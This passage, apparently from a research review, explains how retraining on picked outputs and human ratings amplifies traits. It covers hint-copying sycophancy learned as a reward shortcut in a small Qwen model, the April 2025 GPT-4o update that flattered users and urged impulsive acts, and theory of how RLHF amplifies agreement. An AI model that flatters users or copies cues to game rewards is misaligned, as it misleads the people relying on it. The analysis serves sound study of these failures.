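They tested this with two CIFAR-10 models, one whose users preferred warm colours and one whose users preferred cool ones. Each was trained on half real and half picked images. They then added 2,000 picked images to the warm model's 8,000 training images. This raised the reward of the warm model's users when at most 30% of its generated training data came from the cool model. When the share was larger, it lowered their reward, since much of the extra data reflected the taste of the cool model's users.

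Picking can also backfire even when it adds to the wanted trait each round. Suppose each round of picking adds 1 point of a wanted trait and removes 1 point of another, and the exchange of data carries half of each trait's level over to the other trait in the next round. The second trait also keeps 0.6 of its own level, while the wanted trait keeps none. The wanted trait is at +1 after the first round but settles at −0.67, because the loss of the second trait builds up and lowers the first. Zhang and colleagues give an example with the same reversal, although its feedback is so strong that repeated training would never settle.

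These results cover only two models. *Stability and Diversity of Networked Self-Consuming Generative Ecosystems* (2026) describes the long-term behaviour of larger networks as poorly understood.

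## When the curators' tastes follow the model

The proof that repeated selection maximizes the curators' reward assumes that their preferences stay the same across rounds. Wei and colleagues instead assumed that curators come to like whatever the model shows them.

### Two linked updates

In the model, each output x has a list of features, φ(x), such as how formal or how funny a text is. The raters' taste, w, is a list of weights on the same features. The reward r(x) is the sum of each feature times its weight, so it is highest when an output's features match the raters' taste. Raters pick as before, except that an output's weight in the selection is now e^(τr(x)), where a larger τ means choosier raters.

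Let η be the share of the training data that comes from picked outputs, with reference data making up the rest. If people choose among many candidates, the model's update is

p_next(x) = (1 − η)p_ref(x) + ηp(x)e^(τr(x))/E[e^(τr)]

The raters' taste then moves a fraction β of the way toward the average features of the new model's outputs:

w_next = (1 − β)w + βE_next[φ]

When developers train only on selected outputs (η = 1), the model stops changing once all the outputs it still produces have the same reward. The curators' tastes stop changing once they match the model's average output. Both conditions hold when the model produces only one output and the curators' tastes match it. This is true for any possible output, good or bad, so there are at least as many end states as possible outputs.

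Wei and colleagues prove that an output takes over if it starts with a large enough share of the model's production and the raters' taste starts close enough to that output's features.

### Two outputs and a slight lead

Suppose a model makes two outputs, A and B, with no features in common. The raters then choose between them based only on their lean, d, which is A's reward minus B's and ranges from −1 to 1. Suppose also that they favour A by 9^d to one, so a lean of 1 means nine to one, and let β be 1/2. At the start, A makes up 51% of the outputs, and the raters give both a reward of 0.5.

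In the first round the raters are indifferent, so A stays at 51%. But A's share is 2 points larger than B's, and the raters' lean moves halfway toward that difference, from 0 to 0.01. In the second round they favour A by 9^0.01, or 1.022, to one. That raises A's share to 51.5%, and the lean grows to 0.02. Further rounds give:

| Round | Share of A | Raters' preference for A over B | Average reward |
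|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 51.0% | 1.00 to 1 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 51.5% | 1.05 to 1 | 0.50 |
| 4 | 54.7% | 1.15 to 1 | 0.50 |
| 6 | 64.2% | 1.55 to 1 | 0.53 |
| 8 | 85.3% | 3.14 to 1 | 0.68 |
| 10 | 98.9% | 6.37 to 1 | 0.91 |

Had B started with 51%, B would have taken over in the same way.

A can even win when the raters initially have a slight preference for B, if A starts out more common. Suppose A starts at 51% but the raters initially favour B by 1.022 to one. With a fixed taste, B would eventually take over. When taste follows the model, A's share falls to 50.5% in the first round, but the raters still see slightly more of A than of B. By the end of the second round they prefer A, which goes on to win. If they had favoured B by 1.045 to one at first, B would have overtaken A in the first round and won.

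Wei and colleagues write that any output with even a slight advantage under the current reward eventually dominates. The example shows that this claim is too strong when the raters' taste changes quickly. Their theorem is weaker, and in the example it guarantees a win for A only if A starts with more than 87.5% of the outputs and the raters' taste is already close to A's features.

### How reference data removes the dependence on the start

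Suppose two runs of the loop start with different models and different tastes but use the same reference data. Any difference between the next two models must then come from the outputs that curators picked. If those outputs make up a small enough part of the training set, the models and the tastes that follow them become more alike every round, and both runs end in the same state.

With τ = 5, the value in the paper's experiments, the proof covers only training sets in which less than one part in ten billion comes from picks. Wei and colleagues acknowledge that their constants are worst-case figures. In the A and B example, with equal amounts of A and B in the reference data, a direct calculation shows that 53% reference data is enough to bring every run to equal shares. With 40%, two end states remain, and whichever output gains the lead settles at a share of about 73%.

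### Image and text experiments

Wei and colleagues ran the loop with simulated raters and an image generator trained on the CIFAR-10 photographs. In each of 20 rounds, the generator made 10,000 images, the raters picked 5,000, and the generator trained on those. When the raters started out preferring only airplanes, airplanes rose from about 10% of the images to more than 95%. Cats came to dominate instead when the raters started out preferring cats. With 90% real photographs in the training data, the ten classes stayed roughly equal whether the raters first preferred airplanes or cats. With 50%, airplanes levelled off at around half of the images.

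A second type of image generator changed more slowly, and airplanes made up 58 to 59% of its images after ten rounds in three runs. In the text experiment, the small language model GPT-2 wrote news items on four topics for raters who initially liked only sport. Sport made up more than 90% of its output by the tenth round. However, GPT-2 produced unequal amounts of each topic even when it trained only on real news divided equally among the four.

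These experiments provide little evidence about changing tastes, because β was only 0.01. After 20 rounds, more than 80% of the raters' original taste remained, and a fixed taste for airplanes would have produced much the same takeover, as it did for Ferbach and colleagues. The classes also started with about equal shares, so the runs didn't test whether raters come to prefer a class because it is more common. When the team raised β to 0.3, airplanes took over more slowly. The raters' taste first moved toward the generator's mixed output, which weakened their preference for airplanes.

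The team also calculated which reference data would keep four rare classes (frogs, horses, ships and trucks) at 8% or more each while taking up the smallest share of the training data. An equal mix of all ten classes left all four below 8% even when it made up half of the training data. A mix made up almost entirely of those four classes kept each above 8% with only a third. In the text experiment, the same method kept world news at 14%, just short of the 15% target.

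### Runaway taste in mate choice

Ronald Fisher proposed a similar process to explain extravagant ornaments such as the peacock's tail. Females that prefer long tails mate with long-tailed males, and their offspring tend to inherit genes for both the tail and the preference. Selection for long tails therefore also strengthens the preference, which strengthens the selection further.

Russell Lande gave the first formal model of this in 1981. As *Runaway evolution from male‐male competition* sets it out, the average tail length z and the average preference y are in balance anywhere on the line

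z = θ + (b/c)y

where θ is the best length for survival, b is the strength of sexual selection, and c is the strength of the natural selection that pulls tails back toward θ. The balance is unstable, and tail and preference run away together, if

(G_mf/G_mm)b > c

G_mm is the genetic variance of tail length, and G_mf is its genetic covariance with the preference. G_mf divided by G_mm is how much the preference rises for each unit of tail length. If b is twice c, for instance, runaway requires the preference to rise by more than half a unit for each unit of tail length. According to *Darwin Versus Wallace*, chance changes in a population may be enough to start a runaway, much as a chance lead of 51% would be in the A and B example.

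In Lande's model, the average preference rises because daughters inherit the preference along with the genes for their brothers' tails. No individual female changes her preference. In the retraining loop, the raters' own preferences change, without any inheritance, because of the outputs they have seen.

Bailey and Moore (2012), in *Runaway Sexual Selection Without Genetic Correlations*, showed that exposure can produce runaway in animals too. They assumed that a female's preference depends partly on the males she has met, and that a coefficient Ψ, between −1 and 1, sets the strength of that influence. Female field crickets, for example, become choosier after hearing attractive songs. If Ψ is large enough, preference and ornament undergo runaway evolution together even with no genetic covariance between them. If Ψ is negative, experience weakens the preference. Wei and colleagues' rule allows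 preferences to move only toward what the model produces, so it matters whether people's preferences behave that way.

### Do people's tastes follow models?

The best evidence that models change people's minds concerns opinions. *Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users’ Attitudes on Societal Issues*, by Sterling Williams-Ceci and colleagues, describes two experiments in which 2,582 people wrote about contested issues, some with an assistant whose autocomplete suggestions favoured one side. According to PsyPost's *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics*, these participants' attitudes moved toward that side by nearly half a point on a five-point scale, even if they accepted none of the suggestions. The Transmitter reports that neither a warning beforehand nor a debriefing afterwards prevented the shift. However, the researchers biased the assistant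 deliberately, and they measured views on issues such as the death penalty, not tastes in chatbot replies.

Models also change what people write. In *Reactive Writers* (2026), an analysis of 1,291 writing sessions, positive and critical assistants steered people toward different topics. In *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language*, Abdulhai, White and colleagues (2026) found that different models edit essays in the same direction, toward a style unlike that of any of the human essays, and roughly double the use of emotional language. These changes matter for the loop because published text can become training data, including text that developers take to be human reference data. But neither paper shows that using a model changed what the writers like.

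Two sets of experiments measured preferences more directly. In *AI emotional support is better only when chosen*, Shi, Fang and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned people to discuss an emotional experience for five minutes with either an AI or a human stranger. Afterwards, 70.1% of the AI group said they would choose an AI next time, compared with 45.5% of the human group. The paper's group sizes imply that 68% of the AI group and 62% of the human group had wanted an AI before the conversation, so most of the gap seems to come from the human group becoming less keen on AI, although the questions before and after were not identical. The AI group did find the AI more supportive than they had expected. In a separate 28-day study with OpenAI, 981 people talked to ChatGPT daily, and their preferences moved toward AI and away from humans only when the conversations turned personal.

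People can also tire of a style over longer use. In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) assigned 2,028 British adults to versions of one model that ranged from cold and formal to warm and eager for a relationship. In the first session, people rated the warm versions 11 points more engaging than the cold ones on a 100-point scale. By the twentieth, the difference was 4 points. People with a cold model came to like it more, as Wei and colleagues' rule predicts, but those with a warm model came to like it less.

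Attachment, as seen in people's sadness at the end of conversations, instead grew over the four weeks. It grew faster with the warm versions, though mostly in the final week, when people were about to lose access. In a training loop, ratings would therefore show declining enthusiasm for warmth, while data on continued use might show growing demand. Kirk and colleagues conclude that the short-term preferences developers usually train on overestimate how much people will like such behaviour in the long run.

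### How much of the loop researchers have measured

Glickman and Sharot (2024), in *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*, came closest to reproducing the full feedback loop in the laboratory. Fifty people judged whether groups of faces looked more sad or more happy on average. Exactly half of the groups were sadder, but people answered "sad" 53% of the time. An image classifier trained on their answers classified 65% of the groups as sad. New participants then saw the classifier's answers after giving their own. They answered "sad" 50% of the time before seeing its answers, 56% on average while seeing them, and 61% in the last block of trials. When people learned from other people instead, the bias did not grow.

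The amplification in the classifier is a transmission effect, since nobody selected any of its answers. It came from noise in the training data. When the researchers replaced people's answers with random labels, 53% of them "sad", the classifier labeled every group sad. The researchers did not run the next turn of the loop, which would have trained a second classifier on the people the first one had changed.

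In *The Lock-in Hypothesis*, Qiu, He and colleagues (2025) looked for the full loop in a year of real conversations with ChatGPT models. They measured the variety of moral, political and religious concepts in users' messages. On their main measure, the trend turned downward at each of three switches to a new model version. Over the whole year, though, variety fell among GPT-4 users and rose among GPT-3.5 users. When the team followed heavy users individually, all six measures pointed to a loss of variety after version changes, but only two were statistically significant. The team could not rule out other causes that coincided with the switches, and it called for randomized trials.

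Qiu and colleagues also describe how such a loop could lock in false beliefs. A model learns its users' opinions and repeats them, and the users mistake this for independent confirmation. In their mathematical version, beliefs settle on something false if the product exceeds 1 when the number of users is multiplied by the model's trust in each user and by each user's trust in the model. With 100 users, trust of just over 0.1 in each direction is enough.

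No published study appears to have measured the whole loop in people, in which their picks are used to retrain a model, the retrained model changes their tastes, and their new tastes change what they pick next. Such a study would need at least two rounds of retraining and a comparison group that picks outputs without having used the earlier models.

### When approval rises

If tastes change, the loop does not maximize any fixed reward. In the A and B example, the reward would have to rank A above B when A starts ahead and B above A when B starts ahead, which no fixed reward can do. The average reward still rises from 0.50 to 0.91 in both cases. But the raters' original taste gave both outputs 0.50, so by that taste the final model is no better than the first.

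The change in approval is the sum of two parts. The first is the change from replacing the old outputs with the new ones while keeping the old taste, and the second is the change from then replacing the old taste with the new one. In the example, the first part is zero and the second is +0.41. A company that tracks its share of thumbs-up ratings sees only the total, so its approval rate may rise because the raters' tastes changed, even if the outputs got no better.

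Developers could separate the two by asking people who have used neither model to rate old and new outputs in random order. Such people are becoming scarce, since more than a billion people use language models every week. Having current raters rescore the first model's outputs would be easier. In the example, they would now give A 0.92 and B 0.08, although neither output has changed.

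## Traits that rise in language models although the reward ignores them

When a chatbot becomes more agreeable after training on people's ratings, the raters may have rewarded agreement itself or something that goes with it. Soubki and colleagues avoided this ambiguity by having a program give a reward of 1 if the model's final answer matched the correct one and 0 otherwise. This reward can favour a trait only if answers with that trait are more often correct.

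The team calls a trait a hitchhiker if the reward does not explicitly target it but training still makes it more or less common by changing the probabilities of outputs that have it. They trained their models with GRPO, a widely used form of reinforcement learning that compares each answer's reward with the average for a group of answers to the same question. If all the answers in a group get the same reward, the model learns nothing from that question. Each update is one turn of a retraining loop, so 100 updates cover 100 generations.

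### Rescoring the same answers

Here an answer's fitness is its probability after an update divided by its probability before. To measure it, the team saved a copy of the model after every update. They then took answers the old copy had written and calculated how likely the old and new copies each were to write exactly the same text.

Suppose the old copy wrote four answers to questions that included a user's guess. Two answers agree with the guess and have probability ratios of 1.3 and 1.1. The other two disagree and have ratios of 0.9 and 0.7. These ratios are the fitness values, and their average is 1. If agreement counts as 1 and disagreement as 0, average agreement is 0.5, and the average of fitness times agreement is (1.3 + 1.1)/4 = 0.6. The covariance is therefore 0.6 − 1 × 0.5 = 0.1, so agreement should have risen from 50% to 60%. The team compared such estimates with direct measurements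 from fresh answers written by both the old and new copies.

### A simulated trait and a real one

The first experiment used a simulated model simple enough for exact calculation. For each of 512 prompts, the model chose among 16 possible actions, at random to begin with. Each action had a hidden quality that determined its chance of earning a reward. Each action also either had or lacked a trait that did not affect the reward. In different versions of the experiment, the trait was more common among high-quality actions, less common among them, or unrelated to quality. The trait's initial frequency also varied.

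Over 2,000 updates, the trait became more common when it was correlated with high quality and less common when it was correlated with low quality. The effect can be large. If half of all actions have the trait, and the score that determines which ones have it has a correlation of 0.5 with quality, a model that always chose the best of its 16 actions would show the trait about 83% of the time.

The second experiment used Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct, a half-billion-parameter language model from the Chinese company Alibaba. The model answered arithmetic questions such as (36 + 22) × 6 by choosing among four options. Except in a control condition, the prompt also included a hint, such as a user saying "My guess is B." Soubki and colleagues varied how often the hints were right during training. Each condition had three runs of 100 updates.

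To measure sycophancy, they tested the models on 512 questions, each in two versions with hints naming different wrong options. The score was how often a model chose a wrong option when the hint named it, minus how often it chose that option when the hint named the other one. A model that ignores hints scores 0 even if it is bad at arithmetic, and one that always follows them scores 1.

| Hints correct in training | Runs that ended up following almost every wrong hint |
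|---|---|
| No hints | 0 of 3 |
| 10% | 0 of 3 |
| 25% | 0 of 3 |
| 50% | 1 of 3 |
| 75% | 2 of 3 |
| 90% | 2 of 3 |

The models trained without hints got 99% of the test questions right when given no hints, so the model could do the arithmetic. In every condition, the final estimate, averaged over the three runs, was within 0.016 of the measured change in sycophancy. Three runs per condition are too few to tell whether hints that are right 90% of the time do more harm than hints that are right half the time.

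### Features inside the network

The third experiment tracked traits of a model's internal activity. A sparse autoencoder breaks this activity into thousands of features, only a few of which are active at once. Soubki and colleagues applied one with 32,768 features to a two-billion-parameter Qwen model, which they trained on arithmetic word problems. Before training, they chose 15 features: the five whose activity correlated most strongly with correct answers, the five that correlated most strongly with wrong answers, and five controls that had almost no correlation with either.

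To keep the transmission effect at zero, the team measured the features at one layer and trained only the layers after it. Over 20 updates, features associated with correct answers generally became more active, and those associated with wrong answers less active. The estimated and measured changes had a correlation of 0.98 for these ten features. This excludes the controls, which mostly stayed near their starting levels.

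The features stopped changing after three to five updates, although the model's success rate kept rising, from 16% in the first three updates to 63% in the last three. One possible reason is that the model quickly learned when to stop writing. The program graded the last answer in the text, so a model that solved the problem and then invented and answered another one could lose its reward. Features active mainly in this extra text would drop quickly and then have little room to decrease further.

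In another version, where the team trained all the layers, the transmission effect was on average 55% as large as the measured change for features associated with correct answers, but only 2% as large for features associated with wrong ones. Over the first three updates, selection raised one feature's activity by about 0.10, but the activity still fell by about 0.05 overall. The model was writing more of the kind of text that had activated the feature in the original network, but the same text now activated it less, which lowered its activity by about 0.15.

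Rescoring was unreliable for those three updates. The model had changed so much that a few answers had very large probability ratios, and a sample of 512 answers gave estimates only about as precise as 6 to 12 equally weighted answers would. So the team drew new samples from both copies and measured the two effects without probability ratios. Selection again raised the feature and transmission again lowered it.

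### Why the estimates had to match

For a trait of the text, such as agreement with a hint, the estimate and the measurement can differ only through sampling error. Write p for an answer's probability under the old model, p′ for its probability under the new one, and s for its trait score. Fitness is p′/p, so the average of fitness times trait over the old model's answers is

Σ p × (p′/p) × s = Σ p′s

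which is the trait's average in the new model. The covariance is thus another way of measuring the change that has already happened. It would have matched equally well if the program had rewarded answers at random, because the reward doesn't appear in the formula.

The match still shows that the method is practical. With about a thousand answers per update for each version of the questions, the team could track the hint-following trait closely through 100 updates, even though errors could have built up over that many updates.

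The direct measurements are better evidence that unrewarded traits change. In the simulation, every version used the same reward, and the trait rose or fell according to its association with quality. The features' correlation with reward before training generally matched the direction in which they later moved, which the equation did not guarantee.

### Hitchhiker or shortcut

A trait that correlates with reward may or may not contribute to it. *The Price equation and the causal analysis of evolutionary change* explains the philosopher Elliott Sober's terms for this distinction. There is selection *of* a trait whenever the trait correlates with fitness, but selection *for* it only if the trait causes the difference in fitness.

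Soubki and colleagues' definition of a hitchhiker covers both their simulated trait and hint copying. The simulated trait is a hitchhiker in the stricter sense, because adding or removing it would not change an action's reward. Copying a hint, however, can earn a reward. When 75% of hints are right, a model that copies all of them gets three-quarters of the questions right without doing any arithmetic. The team calls the hint a "tempting shortcut".

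The results fit this description. Models did not learn to copy the hint when it was right 10% or 25% of the time. With four options, a 25% hint is no better than a random guess, and a 10% hint is worse.

Runs with the same hints may have ended so differently because only some models learned to calculate accurately before copying the hints took over. Suppose 75% of the hints are right, and a model at first gets 40% of its own calculations right. Copying gets more reward on average, so training makes it more common. If the model's calculations become more than 75% accurate before copying takes over, training starts to favour calculation instead. If copying takes over first, all eight answers to a question name the same option and get the same reward. Training then has no variation to select on, so the model stays at 75%, even though it could have learned to get nearly everything right.

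But the sycophancy test measured agreement with *wrong* hints, which training never rewarded. A model that skips the arithmetic cannot distinguish right hints from wrong ones, so when copying right hints is rewarded, the model also copies wrong ones. Following wrong hints is therefore a correlated response to this shortcut, like those the breeders' equation Δz = Gβ describes.

Statistics on reward alone cannot separate hitchhikers from shortcuts. If Lande and Arnold's regression includes both the trait and correctness, it gives the trait a slope of zero in either case, because the reward depends only on correctness. To tell the two apart, researchers have to change the trait and see whether accuracy changes.

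Biologists have done such an experiment on the long-tailed widowbird, which Soubki and colleagues use to illustrate hitchhiking. Males have tail feathers about half a metre long. In 1982 Malte Andersson lengthened some males' tails by gluing on extra feathers, and those males mated more successfully. This suggests that long tails help cause mating success, so the widowbird is a better example of selection *for* a trait than of hitchhiking. The equivalent experiment for the internal features would be to raise a feature's activity artificially and see whether the model solves more problems. Until someone does this, the features could be hitchhikers or part of how the model finds the answer.

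Soubki and colleagues also propose hitchhiking as a cause of emergent misalignment, in which training a model on one narrow kind of bad behaviour makes it behave badly in other ways. Their experiments did not test this explanation.

### Can an identity explain anything?

The economist Matthijs van Veelen has long objected to how biologists use the Price equation. His *The problem with the price equation* (2020) argues that the equation is so general that its terms are meaningless unless further assumptions hold. In *The Generalized Price Equation* (2024), he writes that people can be tempted to treat one side of an identity as an explanation of the other.

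Van Veelen's *The general version of Hamilton's rule* gives an example of how a fitted slope can mislead. Parents have a genetic score p between 0 and 1, and their expected number of offspring is 1 + p². A version of the Price equation that fits a straight line to these data gives a slope of 0.98 and reproduces the change in the average score exactly. But the true rule has no linear term, and the slope depends on how the parents' scores are distributed. It is about 1 for scores spread evenly from 0 to 1, and would be about 0.5 for scores spread evenly from 0 to 0.5. Someone who took the first slope as the gene's fixed effect would make a wrong prediction for the second population.

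Van Veelen and colleagues also compare the equation to the football joke that you win by scoring more goals than the other team. Gardner answers that a child learning the game needs to be told this. He considers the equation useful because it defines selection in general, which a model of one particular case cannot do. Frank himself called the equation a "mathematical tautology" in 1995. In his 2012 review, he replies that much of mathematics consists of rewriting the same quantity in different ways, some of which reveal connections that were hard to see before.

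Both sides agree that the equation is an identity and cannot make predictions on its own. Van Veelen's criticism of fitted slopes does not affect Soubki and colleagues' totals, because they calculated the covariance directly instead of fitting a line. It does apply to explanations of those totals. The covariance shows that hint-following spread, but explaining why required comparing runs with good hints to runs with bad ones.

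### From accounting to forecasting

Soubki and colleagues describe their use of the equation as accounting rather than forecasting, because the probability ratios can't be calculated until the model has been updated. To forecast a training run, developers would need what the researchers call a closure, meaning extra assumptions that link the current state of the model and its traits to the next one.

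Such assumptions depend on the trait. Rice notes that if a population has only two types, the average determines the whole distribution, so we can apply the equation repeatedly. For a trait that varies continuously, biologists can get the same result by assuming it follows a bell curve.

For reinforcement learning, a simple assumption is that each update multiplies an answer's probability by 1 + η(r − r̄), where r is its reward, r̄ is the average reward and η is a small constant. The average trait then changes by

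η Cov(r, s)

Developers can calculate this from the old model's answers and rewards alone. In the third experiment, the calculation would generally have predicted the right direction for the ten features correlated with reward. But a forecast that held the covariance at its initial value would soon have overshot, because the features stopped moving after a few updates. The formula also leaves out the fact that rewarding one answer changes the probabilities of others, since all answers depend on the same parameters.

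In 2025 Frank showed how learning algorithms that adjust parameters directly also fit the Price equation. He starts with a population of alternative parameter settings, in which better-performing settings gain weight. As in Δz = Gβ, the change due to selection is then a table of variances and covariances times the slope of fitness. When the population narrows to a single setting, the slope becomes the gradient, which points in the direction of steepest improvement. Frank calls the general form the force-metric-bias law:

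Δθ = Mf + b + ξ

θ is the list of parameters and f is the force, usually the gradient. The metric M determines how far the parameters move in each direction for a given force. The bias b includes other systematic changes, such as momentum from earlier steps, and ξ is random noise. Basic gradient descent uses the same step size in every direction. Adam, the type of algorithm that Soubki and colleagues used, adjusts M as it goes and adds momentum.

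Frank writes that the law is "not an empirical hypothesis", so it cannot tell developers which traits will rise. He distinguishes between describing a change, in which fitness is calculated from what happened, and deducing it from a rule for performance. Gradient descent supplies such a rule. If R is the average reward, T is the average trait and ε is a small step size, one step changes the trait by about

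ε∇T · ∇R

where ∇ stands for the list of slopes with respect to the parameters. An unrewarded trait therefore rises if the parameter changes that increase reward also tend to increase the trait. This takes account of the shared parameters, but it is accurate only for small steps, and developers would have to recalculate it as the model changes.

### Penalizing the unwanted trait

If training amplifies an unwanted trait, Soubki and colleagues suggest subtracting a penalty from the reward:

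r_new = r_task − λs

Here λ sets the strength of the penalty. If λ is 0.3, a correct answer with the trait scores 0.7, a correct answer without it scores 1, and a wrong answer without it scores 0. If λ is above 1, a correct answer with the trait scores lower than a wrong answer without it. Penalties can therefore make a model less accurate, much as breeders who limit a side effect lose some of the improvement they want. Developers also need to know which trait to penalize and how to score it reliably.

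The hint experiment shows how a penalty on agreement could fail. When the hint is right, every correct answer agrees with it. A penalty of 0.3 lowers the reward for these answers from 1 to 0.7, but the team's version of GRPO divides by the spread of rewards within each group, which cancels the reduction. Training would therefore favour copying on these questions as strongly as before. The penalty could discourage copying only on questions with wrong hints. Once a model copied every hint, all eight answers would get the same penalty, so the penalty would have no effect.

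Soubki and colleagues recommend tracking unwanted traits throughout training instead of only at the end, which could reveal copying before it becomes dominant. Developers could also change the training questions so that a shortcut like this one no longer increases the reward. When hints were right no more than 25% of the time, hint-following stayed near zero without any penalty.

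## Sycophancy: how a taste for agreement grew in ChatGPT and in theory

The models that learned to copy hints were rewarded by a program that checked their answers. ChatGPT also learns from feedback from its users, and in April 2025 OpenAI gave that feedback a larger role in training GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT at the time. The updated model flattered people, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI began withdrawing it three days after completing the release.

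### The GPT-4o update

OpenAI published two accounts of what happened. The shorter, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, blames too much attention to short-term feedback, which had made the replies "overly supportive but disingenuous". *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), published a few days later, describes the training and the decision to release.

OpenAI tests many small changes to training separately and then combines them into one update. The last stage is reinforcement learning with several reward signals, such as whether a reply is correct, helpful and safe, and whether users like it. The weight given to each signal shapes the finished model's behaviour.

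The April update combined changes to how OpenAI used user feedback, how ChatGPT remembered its users and how fresh its data was, each of which had looked beneficial on its own. One change added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that the changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. It also said that user feedback sometimes favours agreeable replies, and that memory can make sycophancy worse in some cases.

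Before the release, the model did well on the usual automatic tests, but none of the tests OpenAI used to approve releases measured sycophancy. Some expert testers disliked the change in tone and said the model felt slightly off. In an A/B test, the small number of users who got the new version seemed to like it. OpenAI gave the users' response more weight than the testers' concerns and released the model.

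The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. On Sunday, in response to what it had seen, OpenAI changed the system prompt. On Monday 28 April it began restoring the previous version of the model, which took about a day.

### Selection among replies and among releases

Users' approval affected the model during training, when the new reward favoured the kinds of replies that got a thumbs-up, and again afterwards, when the A/B test favoured the candidate model whose replies people liked. In the two-level Price equation, releases correspond to cages and replies to hens. Muir selected whole cages, which worked against the aggression that benefited individual hens within a cage, but at OpenAI both levels of selection favoured agreeable replies.

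Choosing releases by user approval can make a model much more flattering even if users only slightly prefer flattery. Suppose the current version flatters in 20% of its replies and a candidate does so in 30%. Users give a thumbs-up to 30% of flattering replies and 20% of the others, so the current version has an approval rate of 22% and the candidate 23%. If the company releases whichever model scores higher, approval rises by one percentage point and flattery by ten, because the winner completely replaces the loser. The test would need about 14,000 ratings of each version for a one-point difference to be twice its standard error, which is a small number for a service that had 500 million weekly users.

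The A/B test was also a poor check on the new reward because both used thumbs ratings. OpenAI judges such tests by side-by-side preferences and usage patterns as well, but a bias in the ratings could still affect both the training and the test. Only the expert testers, who judged by a different standard, gave any warning.

OpenAI did not publish the weight of the thumbs reward, the ratings of agreeable and other replies, the results of the A/B test, or any measurement of sycophancy before and after the update. Outsiders therefore cannot calculate a selection effect or a transmission effect, or tell how much of the change came from the thumbs reward, memory, or the newer data. To separate these causes, OpenAI would have to retrain the model several times, leaving out one change each time. It presented its explanation as an early assessment.

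### A covariance formula for sycophancy

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, worked out when training on human preferences should make a model more sycophantic. RLHF, or reinforcement learning from human feedback, uses a reward model trained on people's comparisons. The analysis covers prompts in which the user states or implies a false belief. A reply's agreement, A, is 1 if it endorses the belief and 0 if it corrects it, and a model's sycophancy is its average agreement on such prompts.

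They assume that training finds the best balance between reward and the drift penalty. As in the proof about picked images, a penalty of strength 1/t makes each reply's probability proportional to p₀e^(t·r), where p₀ is its starting probability and r is its reward. So t can stand for either the strength of optimization or the number of rounds of retraining.

The trained model's average agreement is therefore E₀[A e^(t·r)]/E₀[e^(t·r)], where E₀ is an average over the starting model's replies to the same prompt. Subtracting the starting average gives Theorem 1:

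**E_t[A] − E₀[A] = Cov₀(A, e^(t·r))/E₀[e^(t·r)]**

The change in sycophancy is the covariance between agreement and exponentiated reward across the starting model's replies, divided by the average exponentiated reward. This is the selection term of the Price equation, with e^(t·r) as the weight w. There is no transmission term because the theorem assumes perfect optimization. The covariance compares replies to the same prompt, so differences between topics cannot create it.

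When A is either 0 or 1, the formula becomes

change = p(1 − p)(m₁ − m₀)/E₀[e^(t·r)]

Here p is the starting share of agreeing replies, m₁ is the average of e^(t·r) among them, and m₀ is its average among corrections. The factor p(1 − p) is the variance of agreement. Suppose m₁ is 2 and m₀ is 1:

| Starting share, p | p(1 − p) | Change | New share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 0.0196 | +1.9 points | 3.9% |
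| 20% | 0.16 | +13.3 points | 33.3% |
| 50% | 0.25 | +16.7 points | 66.7% |

As in the flattery example, the model's responses vary most when it is equally likely to agree with the user or correct them. But selection changes the probability of agreeing, p, most when p starts below 50%, because the average weight in the denominator also grows with p. If training gives agreement R times the weight of correction, the change is largest when p is 1/(1 + √R), which is 41% when R is 2 and 25% when R is 9.

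Shapira and colleagues write that amplification effectively disappears when the model is confident in its own knowledge. This holds only for a limited amount of optimization, because a low starting rate of agreement delays the growth of sycophancy but doesn't prevent it. If each round doubles the odds of agreement, a model that agrees 2% of the time at first will agree 14% of the time after three rounds and 57% after six.

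With weak optimization, the change in agreement is approximately t Cov₀(A, r), so its direction depends on whether agreeing replies get a higher average reward than corrections. Adding a reward signal can reverse that direction, because the covariance of agreement with a weighted sum of rewards is the weighted sum of the separate covariances. Suppose the primary signal scores agreement 1 point below correction on average, and thumbs ratings score it 3 points above. If thumbs ratings have 20% of the total weight, the combined reward is 0.2 points higher for correction. At 30%, it is 0.2 points higher for agreement, although neither signal has changed. This arithmetic makes OpenAI's explanation plausible, but nobody outside the company can check it without the real weights.

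### Rare replies under strong selection

Average rewards can mislead when optimization is strong, because the exponential gives the highest rewards far more weight than the rest. Suppose a model agrees with a false belief in 20% of its replies. Nine in ten of these agreeing replies are clumsy, with an e^r of 1, and the rest are charming, with an e^r of 4.48. Every correction has an e^r of 1.65. Agreement has the lower average reward, and its share of replies falls from 20% to 17% in the first round of retraining. But the charming replies multiply faster than the corrections, so agreement's share rises to 21% after the second round, 36% after the third and 58% after the fourth.

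A developer who tested this model after one round would conclude that training made it more honest. The raters' taste stayed the same in the later rounds. Shapira and colleagues mention in their main text that sycophancy can fall at first and then rise. In their worked example, however, a few corrections have very high rewards, so sycophancy rises under weak optimization and falls under strong optimization.

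Developers can also select replies without retraining. In best-of-N selection, the model writes N replies to a prompt, a reward model scores them, and the user sees only the one with the highest score. Let U be the share of the model's possible replies that score no higher than a given reply. Theorem 3 is

change = N Cov₀(A, U^(N−1))

A reply's fitness is N·U^(N−1). When N is 16, the best reply has a fitness of 16, one at the 90th percentile has 3.3, and the median reply has 0.0005. The formula describes the sampling itself, so unlike Theorem 1, it doesn't assume that training succeeds. Fitness depends only on the order of the rewards, not their size.

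In the example, the charming replies (2% of the total) rank highest, then come the corrections (80%), and the clumsy agreement (18%) comes last. The user sees an agreeing reply if at least one of the N is charming or if all N are clumsy:

| Number of replies, N | Chance that the user sees agreement |
|---|---|
| 1 | 20% |
| 2 | 7% |
| 4 | 8% |
| 16 | 28% |
| 64 | 73% |

Choosing between two replies mostly removes the clumsy ones. With 64 replies, at least one is probably charming.

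### How raters' bias becomes the reward's bias

The theorems so far take the reward as given. Shapira and colleagues trace it back to raters who compare pairs of replies. In the Bradley-Terry model, the first reply's reward minus the second's equals the log-odds that raters prefer the first to the second. Only comparisons between an agreeing reply and a correction provide direct evidence about agreement, so the paper defines the raters' bias, B, as the average log-odds in favour of agreement over those pairs.

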